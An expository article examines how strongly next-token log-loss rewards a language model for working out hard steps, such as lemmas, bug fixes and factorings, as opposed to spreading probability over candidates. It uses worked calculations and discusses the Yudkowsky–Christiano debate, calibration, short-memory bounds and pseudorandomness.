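# Hedging or solving: what log-loss training rewards at hard reasoning steps

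## Next-token prediction and the dispute over what it demands

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Developers train it to predict an enormous body of writing piece by piece, and they score each prediction with a penalty called the log-loss. Most pieces are easy to predict, but occasionally the next one depends on something the writer had to work out, such as which lemma closes a proof, which change fixes a bug, or what a long multiplication comes to. The model can work out the answer before it appears in the text, or it can spread its probability over plausible answers and receive a moderate penalty. How strongly the penalty favours working out the answer matters for a dispute, ongoing since 2023, over whether learning to predict human writing requires more ability than the writers had.

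### What the model outputs and how training scores it

The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

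The network's last step produces a raw score for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one, as Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large Language Models*. One run from input to probabilities, called a forward pass, goes through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, so the number of serial steps is the same whether the next token is "the" or the answer to a hard problem. A layer can also use what lower layers computed at earlier positions in the text, which gives the network more computation to draw on but doesn't add serial steps.

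Log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. If the sentence goes on with "all", the example model's loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats; if it goes on with "that", the loss is 2.53 nats. The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, rises by 0.693 nats each time that probability halves, and is infinite when the probability is zero. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the losses along a text add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole text. Training lowers this sum by gradient descent. The training program works out which small change to each of the network's weights would reduce the loss, then shifts all the weights a little in that direction.

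During this training, the network always predicts from the true preceding text, never from its own output. This is called teacher forcing. If the model puts most of its probability on "the" after "So long and thanks for", but the next word in the text is "all", its next prediction is still based on "So long and thanks for all". Similarly, if a model fails to predict the lemma in a proof, the failure raises its loss only at the token where the lemma appears. When it predicts later tokens, the lemma's name is already in its input.

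### Why an uncertain predictor should spread its probability

Log-loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probabilities. Suppose it rains on 70% of days and a forecaster has no way to tell the wet days from the dry. Her average loss is 0.61 nats if she says 70% every day, 0.69 if she says 50%, and 0.93 if she says 95%, because her loss on each dry day is then 3 nats. Some other penalties reward overconfidence. If the penalty is one minus the probability she gave to what happened, it averages 0.42 a day when she says 70% but only 0.30 when she says rain is certain.

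The general proof is short. Let p(x) be the true probability of each outcome x and q(x) the stated one. The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the outcomes, which the forecaster's answer cannot change. The second term is the penalty for misstating the probabilities. Because ln z is at most z − 1, the sum Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which is zero when both sets of probabilities run over the same outcomes and sum to one. So the penalty is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p everywhere.

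Wiegmann and colleagues conclude that a language model learns the distribution of continuations when it sees enough cases with the same preceding tokens and different continuations. A hard step in a proof rarely occurs twice word for word, but the same type of context does recur. If a network cannot tell apart a thousand proofs that have reached a similar-looking point, the derivation applies to them as a group, and the best output is the frequency of each continuation within that group. This holds even if each proof, taken alone, has a single correct next step.

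### Hedging and solving

Suppose a proof in analysis has to swap a limit and an integral. It reads "we may exchange the two by the" and breaks off just before naming the theorem that justifies the step. The two main candidates are the monotone convergence theorem and the dominated convergence theorem. The first applies if the functions are non-negative and never decrease along the sequence. The second applies if the functions converge and one function with a finite integral bounds them all in absolute value.

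A predictor can hedge here by spreading its probability over the plausible next steps without computing which is right. Based on the wording and how often mathematicians use each result, it might put 0.6 on "dominated", 0.3 on "monotone" and the rest elsewhere. Or it can solve the step by going back to the definition of the functions, finding that they rise and then fall, finding a bound for them, and putting 0.95 on "dominated". When the next word is "dominated", the loss is 0.51 nats for the hedge and 0.05 for the solution. The residual gain from solving is the reduction in loss relative to the best available hedge, averaged over all such cases.

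Almost all of the difference in loss falls on the token "dominated", the decision point where the author's choice first shows. The words "convergence theorem" that follow add almost no loss for either predictor. Hedging also requires some mathematics, since the predictor has to recognize that the sentence is about exchanging limits. Solving does not always lead to near-certainty, because sometimes both theorems apply and the author picked one out of habit. In that case, working through the mathematics narrows the options to two, and the predictor still has to predict which one the author prefers.

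### Yudkowsky's argument that prediction can be harder than writing

The dispute over how much problem-solving is needed to predict text took its present shape in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet, and to say whether the task stops getting harder at the level of human intelligence. He later explained in the post's discussion on LessWrong that he was attacking the view that AIs trained on human text learn to imitate it and so cannot become smarter than the people who wrote it. He argued that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the process it predicts.

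Yudkowsky's simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes, such as 8633, 89, 97. The writer can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a predictor sees 8633 first and has to factor it. For primes of several hundred digits, the multiplication is still trivial for a computer, while no one has published a practical method for factoring the product on an ordinary machine. Only the first prime is hard to predict, because under teacher forcing the model is then given the correct first prime and can find the second by division. Yudkowsky granted that GPT would obviously fail at this for primes of any significant size, and used the example to illustrate the principle.

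Pairs of a hash and its plaintext work the same way. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters that looks random. Computing the hash takes almost no time, but for good hash functions nobody knows a better way to recover the text than trying candidates. Yudkowsky compared the predictor's task with that of a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator only has to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Such a generator could choose a text, hash it, and print the hash followed by the text.

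One participant in the LessWrong discussion followed this contrast through to a nearly pure case of hedging. Suppose a language model internally picks a text, computes its hash and puts its probability on that hash. The real document almost certainly contains some other text, so the model incurs a very large loss. It does far better to give each character of the hash its base rate, 1 in 16 if the string is hexadecimal, and then to predict the text as if the hash were not there. When such a model writes, it prints a random hash followed by an unrelated text. This is a poor imitation of the document, but the strategy predicts the real document much better than one that makes the hash and text match. The participant added that the text must be hard to guess from the context. If the context left only a handful of candidates, the model would do better to hash each of them and compare.

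Both examples depend on the text giving the result before what produced it. Tom Shlomi generalised the point in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. He argued that a predictor that met every event in causal order could not do better than the process that generated the events, but that texts often describe an outcome before the details. If a chess record names the winner before it lists the moves, for example, a good enough predictor has to find moves that lead to that result, and one could ask it for superhuman play by writing at the top that White wins. He thought real networks would fall far short of the extreme versions of this because of their architecture and training, not because of the loss.

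Other examples do not depend on reversed order. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment showed, and a news story reports what happened on a given day. The writers observed these things and did not have to foresee them. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, published in the newsletter *AGI Friday* in 2026, gives a medical version that it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors who do not understand a new disease can still record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever, but predicting the fever reliably takes a theory of the disease. The article concedes that a weaker network can rely on the fact that "cough" and "fever" tend to occur together, but holds that as accuracy rises, the network "at some point" comes to encode a model of the disease. The example does not show whether training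 reaches that point or stops at the co-occurrence.

People also spend hours or days on much of what they publish, with drafts and deletions that the reader never sees, whereas the network gets one forward pass per token. Yudkowsky put a forward pass at 200 serial steps for GPT-4, "or however many layers it's got", and observed that a human can spend an hour writing a rap battle that the loss function rewards a model for predicting on the fly. He similarly noted that people make calculation errors without trying to, but a model is rewarded for predicting which error a person will make.

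Yudkowsky concluded from these examples that it is "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. The examples do show that the lowest achievable loss is far below what human ability would reach, and that a model that matches the people who wrote its training text can still reduce its loss. Hardly anyone in the discussion contested this, but they disagreed about what follows from it. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that the task has unlimited difficulty in the limit but objected that little follows from this about what a system with limited computation will learn. In a later exchange about *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a commenter defending the post reduced its claim to the modest one that the objective does not stop rewarding improvement at the human level. On that reading the argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how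 strong the reward is.

### Christiano's encrypted game

Paul Christiano, who had earlier led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, agreed with Yudkowsky that GPT is best thought of as a predictor and that it would become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he did not think the difficulty of the task was very informative. He argued that a model can keep improving at prediction more or less indefinitely, that GPT-4 was nowhere near the upper end, and that reaching GPT-4's level of loss was probably much easier than doing a human's task as well as humans do.

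Another reader asked why a task's difficulty should not matter just because performance is far from the limit. Christiano answered with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose security rests on the difficulty of factoring large products of primes. Playing this game optimally means breaking RSA, so in one sense it is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Suppose a policy trained on the game wins 33% of the time. A policy that always plays rock does as well against an opponent who picks at random, so it would be silly to credit the trained policy with anything just because its task is hard.

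The game translates directly into log-loss. Suppose the model predicts the opponent's move instead of answering it, the moves are random, and the encryption includes the usual random padding, so that the three moves do not produce three recognisable ciphertexts. A model that assigns probability 1/3 to each move has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, per round, and a model that breaks the cipher has a loss of zero. The residual gain is the full 1.10 nats in every round of training, but no feasible network will achieve any of it, so a large incentive can have no effect on what the network learns.

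The analogy with this game is imperfect because partial progress usually helps on an ordinary hard step but not on a well-made cipher. In the proof above, a network that detects one function in the sequence dipping below its predecessor has ruled out monotone convergence and moved most of the way from the hedge to the solution. Christiano's example therefore shows that a hard task does not guarantee a capable system, but it does not show that language models are at the equivalent of a 33% win rate when they reach a lemma.

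Average prediction performance does not settle the dispute either. Buck, Fabien and Lawrence compared models with people who played a word-guessing game on internet text, and reported the result in *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*. Yet Yudkowsky himself wrote that GPT-4 was still not as smart as a human in many ways. A model can beat people on average by assigning better probabilities to millions of ordinary continuations, so its average score is weak evidence of what it does at the few tokens where someone had to think.

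So the dispute depends on three questions that neither the list of primes nor the encrypted game settles. The first is how much further a network can reduce its loss at the hard steps of ordinary text by solving them rather than hedging well. The second is whether a network with a fixed number of layers can achieve that reduction. Checking whether a sequence increases may fit into one forward pass, but inverting a hash will not. The third is whether gradient descent, starting from a network that already hedges well, finds weights that solve the step when such weights exist.

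## How much of the loss hedging removes, at one step and over a whole text

How strongly log-loss rewards solving a hard step depends on how good the best hedge is. Suppose a mathematician is writing a proof in a field with 10,000 citable lemmas and needs one of them for the next step. A predictor trained on enough mathematical text can use the topic and the shape of the expression to narrow the choice to 8 plausible lemmas. Only 1 of the 8 works, and finding out which takes some mathematics. For simplicity, we assume that each lemma's name is a single token and that the author always cites the right one.

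A predictor with no information about the field gives each lemma a probability of 1/10,000, and its loss is ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats. If it divides its probability evenly among the 8 plausible lemmas, its loss is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. If it solves the step and puts all its probability on the right lemma, its loss is zero. The even hedge therefore removes 7.13 of the 9.21 nats, or 77%, without identifying which of the 8 lemmas the proof needs. Solving the step removes the remaining 2.08 nats.

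The 77% figure depends on the starting point. With 100,000 citable lemmas, it would be 82%. If the comparison starts instead from a predictor based only on how often mathematicians cite each lemma, and its loss is 5 nats, hedging removes only 58% of that loss. The residual gain is 2.08 nats in all of these cases, so it measures the incentive to solve better than the percentage does.

### From hedging to solving by degrees

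Each time a predictor halves a list of equally likely candidates, it saves 0.693 nats, or one bit. Getting from 10,000 lemmas to 8 takes a little over ten halvings, and getting from 8 to 1 takes three more. The Interconnects newsletter article *How scaling changes model behavior* similarly explains the loss, measured in bits, as the number of yes-no questions still needed to reach the answer. Answering one of these questions saves the same amount whether it takes only the word "measurable" or a page of algebra.

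There is no sharp line between hedging and solving. If four of the eight lemmas require a compact space and the space in the proof isn't compact, a predictor that checks this condition has a loss of 1.39 nats. Another check that leaves two lemmas reduces the loss to 0.69. Ranking the lemmas also lowers the loss, even when the predictor can't rule any out. Suppose the top-ranked lemma is right 40% of the time, the next 20%, the next two 10% each and the last four 5% each. A predictor that states these probabilities has an average loss of 1.75 nats, 0.33 less than it would have by giving all eight equal probability.

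How often a model's first choice is correct is a poor guide to how much of the loss it has removed, because some kinds of partial progress reduce the loss much more than others. A predictor might favor one of the eight lemmas and be right a quarter of the time, twice the rate of chance, but be unable to distinguish between the other seven. Its loss is 2.02 nats, only 0.06 less than with a uniform guess. A predictor that has ruled out four lemmas can also name the right one only a quarter of the time, but its loss is 1.39 nats because it puts no probability on those four.

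The narrowed list must also still contain the right lemma. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) distinguish how concentrated a model's probabilities over final answers become from how much probability the valid answers gain. They prove that a model can become more certain without becoming more likely to give a valid answer. They then had sixteen models write out solutions to benchmark problems, and calculated how closely a model's uncertainty about the answer tracked its loss on the correct one as the solution progressed.

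On a set of grade-school word problems, the correlation was 0.78 for the base form of Qwen2.5-14B, trained only on next-token prediction. It was about −0.3 for the base forms of LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which tended to lose probability on the right answer as they became more confident. The correlation was higher for all three models after instruction tuning. The models were following their own working, not predicting a human's, so the result bears only indirectly on what they do at a lemma. But it means that a confident prediction is not by itself evidence that a model has solved anything.

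### A solver that is sometimes wrong

Suppose a network can carry out the derivation but makes slips, and reaches the right lemma 70% of the time. If it puts 70% on the lemma it reaches and divides the other 30% evenly among the remaining seven, its average loss is 1.19 nats, which is 0.88 less than the even hedge. If it puts 99% on its lemma instead, its average loss rises to 1.97 nats, which removes nearly all of that saving.

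The two versions are equally good at the mathematics, but they differ in how much they lose in the 30% of cases where the derivation goes wrong. With 99% on one lemma, the other seven share 1%, so the loss when one of them turns up is 6.55 nats. At a stated confidence of 99.3%, the solver does no better on average than a predictor that has not attempted the derivation, and at 99.9% it does clearly worse, with an average loss of 2.66 nats. *Soft-Bayes* (2019), a paper on combining the advice of several forecasters, notes that under log-loss even a single round of poor prediction can lead to a large loss.

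The table gives the average loss in nats for solvers of different accuracy.

| How often the solver's lemma is right | Loss if it states its true accuracy | Loss if it always states 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (chance) | 2.08 | 5.73 |
| 25% | 2.02 | 4.92 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 3.28 |
| 70% | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A predictor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are correct. A calibrated solver never does worse than the even hedge, however bad its mathematics, because at chance level its prediction is the even hedge. A solver that always states 99% has to be right 68% of the time to match the hedge's loss. The middle column also shows that the loss falls faster at high accuracy. Going from chance to 25% accuracy lowers it by 0.06 nats, while going from 70% to 90% lowers it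 by 0.67.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025), a paper on training classifiers, splits log-loss into a refinement error and a calibration error. The refinement error is the loss that would remain after replacing each stated distribution with the actual outcome frequencies in the cases where it is stated. The calibration error is the extra loss from stating a different distribution, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL error. For the solver that is right 70% of the time and states 99% confidence, the refinement error is 1.19 nats and the calibration error is 0.78 nats. A better derivation would reduce the refinement error, but only more accurate confidence can remove the calibration error.

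So log-loss rewards computation only to the extent that the network can estimate how reliable the result is, and it rewards better estimates even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose the 70% solver is right 95% of the time on half of the proofs and 45% of the time on the other half. If it can tell the two halves apart and adjusts its confidence accordingly, its average loss falls from 1.19 to 1.03 nats, although it gets no more lemmas right.

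### What solving cannot remove

In the example so far, exactly one lemma works, so a perfect solver could bring the loss to zero. Real proofs rarely have only one option that works. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) splits the expected loss into miscalibration, information loss and irreducible uncertainty. Information loss comes from whatever the available text settles but the prediction doesn't reflect. In the lemma example, all 2.08 nats of the even hedge are information loss. Irreducible uncertainty is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor that used all the information in the preceding text.

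Some of it comes from steps with several correct continuations. If two of the eight lemmas work and authors choose each equally often, a perfect solver still has a loss of 0.69 nats, and the residual gain drops from 2.08 to 1.39. *Language Modelling via Learning to Rank* (2021) points out that people can continue most contexts with several words, which it calls the branching set, while training treats the one word in the text as the only right answer. Over many texts that doesn't distort the incentive, because log-loss is a proper scoring rule, but it does limit how far any amount of mathematical ability can reduce the loss at a given step.

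The author's taste is partly predictable. If mathematicians prefer the more elementary of the two working lemmas nine times out of ten, the solver that knows this has a loss of 0.33 nats instead of 0.69. If this author has already cited that lemma twice, the loss may be lower still. A predictor can learn these preferences without being able to do the derivation, so some of the loss that remains after a simple hedge can be removed without solving.

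Wording adds loss for both hedgers and solvers. The author can write "by" or "using" before the lemma's name, and if the two are equally common, that choice adds 0.69 nats, as much as halving the list of possible lemmas removes. Authors also make mistakes. If 2% of proofs cite one of the seven wrong lemmas, even a predictor that always identifies the right one has an average loss of at least 0.14 nats.

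This makes the residual gain hard to estimate from a trained model's loss. A loss of 2.08 nats at a lemma could mean that only one of eight candidates is right and the model hasn't identified it. It could also mean that all eight are right and authors choose among them at random, in which case the even hedge is the best possible prediction. Telling these cases apart requires working through the mathematics or finding a predictor that does better.

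### Bug fixes and numerical answers

The same calculation applies to fixing a bug in a 40-line function with 25 conceivable edits to each line. Complete ignorance gives a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats. The error message suggests that a loop stops one item too early. Four lines deal with the loop, and each has two plausible edits, so eight candidates remain. An even hedge over them has a loss of 2.08 nats, 70% less than under complete ignorance. Unlike the lemma, the fix appears in two stages, because a patch shows which line changes before it shows the change. The hedge's loss is 1.39 nats on the line and 0.69 on the edit.

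Programmers can often fix the same bug in more than one place, such as the loop bound or a comparison inside the loop, so part of the 2.08 nats may be irreducible. A comment above the changed line that reads "include the last item" moves the decision point earlier, so most of the uncertainty falls on the comment and the edit becomes easy to predict.

Hedging removes less of the loss on a final numerical answer than on the lemma. If the answers to an exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, uniform guessing again gives a loss of 6.91 nats, but the topic of the question narrows down the number much less than it narrowed down the lemma. If a rough estimate leaves 100 values about equally likely, the loss is 4.61 nats, so hedging has removed only 33%, and the residual gain is more than twice that of the lemma. The author's taste also barely affects the answer, apart from choices such as writing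 1/2 or 0.5. The residual gain is this large only if the text doesn't already imply the answer. When the author has written out the working, the last line usually contains the answer, and the predictor mostly just has to copy it.

### Why the missed lemma costs only once

Because of teacher forcing, the hedger and the solver predict from the same text once the lemma's name has appeared. If the rest of the proof follows from that text without further hard choices, they predict it equally well. Over a passage of 500 tokens, failing to solve the step adds 2.08 nats to the total loss, or about 0.004 nats per token. If the loss otherwise averages 2 nats per token, solving the step lowers the total by about 0.2%.

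The same thing happens on a smaller scale inside words. In the 2020 essay *scaling hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern describes a model that predicts text letter by letter. After "Jefferson", it should put some probability on a "W" in case "Washington" is coming, and if the "W" appears, it should put all its probability on "ashington". Another of his examples is a sentence saying that Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random gets the pronoun wrong half the time, which any reader would notice. But understanding pronouns perfectly lowers the loss by only one bit over the whole sentence, or less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern estimates that long-range errors, such as treating a character as dead ten sentences after calling her alive, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

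Gwern concluded that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that the final small reductions in loss require most of what people think of as intelligence. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a post its author no longer fully endorsed on publication, used similar reasoning to raise a more pessimistic possibility. If most of the abilities people care about depend on the last small part of the loss, developers might have to scale up their models by an enormous factor to reach them. The lemma arithmetic supports the point on which Gwern and nost agree, that a tiny difference in average loss can accompany a large difference in ability. It doesn't show how soon training reaches that part of the loss, where solving a lemma competes with every other skill for the network's capacity.

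An author may also use a lemma without naming it, for example by writing "a standard argument gives". Evidence about which lemma is meant then arrives gradually, but the total extra loss from hedging has the same upper limit. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), a paper on data compression, gives the general rule. Suppose eight experts each assume a different lemma and predict the whole text accordingly. A hedger starts with a weight of 1/8 on each expert and shifts weight towards those whose predictions come true. The probability this mixture gives to the whole text is the average of the eight experts' probabilities, so it is at least 1/8 of the best expert's. Taking logarithms shows that the hedger's total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most ln 8, or 2.08 nats, however long the text is.

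The guarantee assumes that the right lemma stays the same throughout and that the hedger can work out what each of the eight lemmas would imply for the text. Someone who can follow a proof but can't find its key step is in roughly this position, but a reader who can't follow the proof even after seeing the step will keep incurring extra loss.

### A theorem about forgetting

A predictor that forgets earlier text also pays a limited price, and the reason is similar. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, compare an ideal predictor, which knows the true probabilities and sees the entire past, with one that sees only the last L tokens. They call the second predictor a Markov model and let it state the true frequency of each next token given those L tokens. Their Proposition 1 bounds its average excess loss:

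average excess loss per token ≤ I / L

Here I is the mutual information between past and future, or how much knowing the past reduces the ideal predictor's total expected loss on everything that follows. If all the past reveals about the future is which of eight equally likely lemmas will be used, I is 2.08 nats. If I is 100 nats and the predictor is given the last 1,000 tokens, its average excess loss is at most 0.1 nats per token.

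The proof cuts the text into blocks of L tokens and first bounds the excess loss of a predictor that uses only the earlier tokens in the current block. Whenever the older text would have helped predict a token, that token carries information about the older text, which the predictor can use for the rest of the block. Its expected excess losses over the block add up to the information that the older text carries about the block, which is at most I. The Markov model uses the last L tokens, which always include the ones this predictor uses, so on average it does at least as well. Its expected excess loss over L tokens is therefore at most I, and dividing by L gives the bound.

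The important quantity is how much information the past gives about the future, however far back the relevant text lies. One of the paper's examples is a source that endlessly repeats a long string of zeros and ones. If the string has a million digits and looks random, the last twenty usually narrow the current position down to one or two possibilities, and a few more settle it, even though perfect prediction seems to require remembering the whole string and keeping one's place in it.

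Sharan and colleagues saw this as good news for uses such as financial forecasting, where average accuracy matters, but as a kind of negative result for language. A model that can't represent the long-range structure of a story can still get a good average score, so they concluded that average error is "not a good metric for training and evaluating models" where that structure matters. They suggested scoring models only at selected positions, which is close to testing them on questions. Giving more weight to uncommon words would be a milder change, but they suspected that a similar bound might hold there too.

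*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes a similar complaint. It notes that average loss falls smoothly as models grow, while accuracy on individual tasks may rise, level off or decline. It hypothesizes that averaging over many tokens hides the relevant signal.

Measurements on real text also suggest that language models can usually predict the next token from nearby words alone. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) cut away the beginning of passages of up to 7,000 tokens to see how little context three models needed. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens were enough. The researchers infer that training on average loss is skewed towards short-range patterns.

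But they only counted tokens that the model had predicted correctly, with a lead of at least 20 percentage points over its second choice. This excludes unsolved lemmas, so the figure describes the easy part of the text. When Vakilian and colleagues compared the model's full set of probabilities instead of its top choice, and required a close match, the model needed most of the context at many more positions. So a good hedge may depend on distant text even where the top choice does not.

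### How far the theorem reaches

The bound doesn't give a practical way to build a language model, because learning the frequencies by counting takes on the order of d^(L+1) sequences, where d is the vocabulary size and L is the window length. With 50,000 tokens and a window of only ten, that is about 5 × 10^51. Sharan and colleagues also proved that faster methods can't avoid large data requirements in general, assuming a conjecture about the hardness of certain logical puzzles. They studied hidden Markov models, in which the source moves between n unobservable states and I is at most ln n. Under that conjecture, every reasonably fast algorithm needs an amount of data exponential in I divided by the permitted error for some of these sources. They showed separately that some sources require a window of about ln n divided by the permitted error, even for a predictor with unlimited computing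 power.

These are worst cases. The difficult sources rely on parity (whether a sum is odd or even), and a little noise destroys the pattern. The paper suggests that less data may suffice for sequences that stay predictable when some tokens are corrupted. Ordinary prose is probably more like these sequences, and neural networks generalise across similar passages instead of counting exact repetitions.

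A more serious limitation for language is that I doesn't seem to be fixed. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, used a large LLaMA model to estimate how much the first half of a passage reveals about the second half. In books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia articles, this mutual information grew as a power of the length over thousands of tokens. If it grows as L^β, the block argument gives a bound on excess loss that shrinks as L^(β−1), which is slower than 1/L. They cite earlier estimates of β from about 0.5 to 0.95, but question the methods behind several. Making the window a hundred times as long cuts the bound to a tenth if β is 0.5, but only to 40% if β is 0.8. So forgetting adds more loss in long texts than a fixed I would suggest, although the excess loss per token still falls as the window grows.

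The theorem is also about limits on memory, not on computation. If the definitions and the earlier steps of the proof all lie within the last L tokens, the best Markov model predicts the right lemma with certainty, however much computation the derivation takes. Proposition 1 therefore can't show that failing to do the derivation adds little loss. The same reasoning applies to the lemma example only because the lemma's name, once printed, gives the hedger the result of the derivation in a usable form.

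### When not solving costs again and again

The loss on a multi-digit result can spread over several tokens. The product of 437 and 682 is 298,034. Rounding to 440 × 680 suggests that it starts with 29, and multiplying the last digits, 7 × 2 = 14, shows that it ends in 4. If a predictor reads one digit at a time and has no idea about the three digits in between, it loses 2.30 nats at each of them, or 6.91 in total, because seeing one doesn't help it predict the next.

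The total is still only the uncertainty about one number out of 1,000, and it would be the same if the three digits formed a single token. But it falls within a six-digit string, so it averages 1.15 nats per digit, compared with 0.004 per token for the lemma. Partial solving helps here too. Multiplying 37 by 82 gives 3,034, which determines the tens digit and removes 2.30 nats. If the product appears again later in the text, the predictor can copy it with almost no loss.

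The loss from hedging adds up over independent subproblems. If a passage of 500 tokens contains twenty steps like the one with the lemma, and the answer to one gives no information about the others, a hedger loses 41.6 nats, or 0.083 per token. The loss per token is higher in an answer key. For 100 questions with five options each, a predictor that hasn't worked out any of the answers loses 161 nats, or 0.80 per token if each entry consists of a question number and a letter. The ceiling for the eight experts doesn't apply here, because a different expert is right for each question and the weights that the hedger has built up on one don't help with the next.

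Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors works the same way, since factoring one number doesn't reveal the factors of the next. Real proofs usually fall between these lists and the single lemma. An early lemma often reveals the strategy and narrows the later choices, but each new construction or estimate can still add to the loss.

Texts that print the answer before the working are harder to classify. The order makes no difference to an ideal predictor's total loss, because the answer and the working have the same joint probability in either order, as long as both versions contain the same information. But the order can matter a lot for a limited predictor. When the working comes first, the predictor can solve the problem one line at a time and copy the answer from the last line. When a three-digit answer comes first, it has to solve the whole problem at once or incur a loss of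 several nats. The answer then helps it predict the working, so if the remaining steps are routine, it again incurs the large loss only once.

If an answer reveals little about how the author reached it, knowing the answer makes the rest of the text only slightly easier to predict. Suppose a paper announces that a conjecture is false and then gives a counterexample. An even hedge between "true" and "false" incurs a loss of 0.69 nats at the announcement. If the counterexample is one of 1,000 equally plausible graphs, a predictor that can't find it incurs another 6.91 nats when the graph appears, even though it already knows the conjecture is false. In Tom Shlomi's chess record, the announcement at the top that White wins rules out very few moves at any one turn. A predictor that can't work out how White wins therefore incurs a little extra loss at every move that it would otherwise have expected.

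## When a determined answer looks random to a limited predictor

Once a proof's definitions are in place, often only one lemma works as the next step. That step then has zero entropy given the text, because a predictor with unlimited computing time would give it a probability of 1. A predictor with less time may do no better than guessing. The 87,653rd decimal digit of π, for example, is fully determined, but a predictor that can't compute it in the time available does best to give each digit a probability of 1/10. Its loss is then 2.30 nats, the same as for a fair ten-sided die.

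### Pseudorandom generators

Cryptographers rely on an extreme version of this. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits. It is secure if no polynomial-time test (one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the seed's length) can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage.

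Suppose the generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits of output. The seed determines the whole output, so the output's entropy is only 256 bits, or 177 nats. After reading the first thousand bits, a predictor could in principle try all 2^256 seeds, find the one that fits and predict the remaining 999,000 bits without loss, but no computer can carry out that search. A predictor that gives every bit a probability of 1/2 has a total loss of about 693,000 nats, and if the generator is secure, no feasible predictor does noticeably better.

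The definition is stated in terms of tests, but Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that an equivalent definition can be stated in terms of predicting the next bit. A program that guesses the next bit correctly 51% of the time is a test, since it would be right only 50% of the time on coin tosses. Conversely, suppose a test accepts the generator's output more often than coin tosses, by a margin ε. Replacing n coin tosses with the generator's bits, one at a time from the left, raises the acceptance rate by ε in total, so at least one replacement raises it by ε/n or more. A predictor can guess that bit at random, fill in the bits after it with coin tosses and run the test. If it keeps the guess when the test accepts and reverses it otherwise, it is right with a probability of at least 1/2 + ε/n.

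Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove a version of this result for log-loss. On average, a polynomial-time model saves at most a bit or two over uniform guessing on the generator's whole output string, plus a term that is negligible if the generator is secure. Because probabilities sum to one, a model can give at most one string in 2^t a probability at least 2^t times the uniform one. The chance that it saves t bits or more on a random string is therefore at most 1/2^t. If it saved that much noticeably more often on the generator's output, it could be used to distinguish that output from random strings, which a secure generator rules out. Adding up these chances over all t gives the bound.

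Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist. The theorem also concerns what happens as seeds grow longer, so we can't use it to identify which strings a particular network will be unable to predict.

### Hashes and prime factors

In Yudkowsky's hash example, solving would bring a large gain that no feasible predictor can get. Suppose each line of a file gives a hash of 64 hexadecimal digits and then the text it came from, and that an ideal predictor would lose 100 nats on the text alone. It would also lose only 100 nats on the whole line, because the text determines the hash. A feasible predictor can do no better than hedge, giving the 16 possible digits equal probability. It loses ln 16 nats at each digit of the hash, or about 177 nats in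 all, and then another 100 on the text. Solving would avoid those 177 nats on every line, far more than the 2.08 nats at the lemma.

Prime factors are slightly easier for a feasible predictor. Once all but the last few digits of the first prime have appeared, the predictor can try each possible ending and check it by division. Before that, apart from the first one or two digits, it has almost no usable information, and the best known prediction is a uniform distribution over the ten digits, which gives a loss of 2.30 nats per digit.

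A function can be one-way even if much of its input is predictable, since the definition only rules out recovering the whole input. This limits what Finzi and colleagues can prove about the order of a text. They consider a one-way function that permutes the n-bit strings, and compare a document that prints the input first with one that prints the output first. An ideal predictor has the same total loss on both. For polynomial-time predictors, the loss is higher on the output-first document, by a margin that eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. The proof uses the predictor to invert the function by drawing one sample from its probabilities. This succeeds with a chance equal to the average probability the predictor gives the right input, so that average must be negligible. For n = 1,000, log n is about 10 bits, while the largest possible margin is about 1,000 bits. The theorem therefore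 guarantees only a small part of the difference that cryptographers expect.

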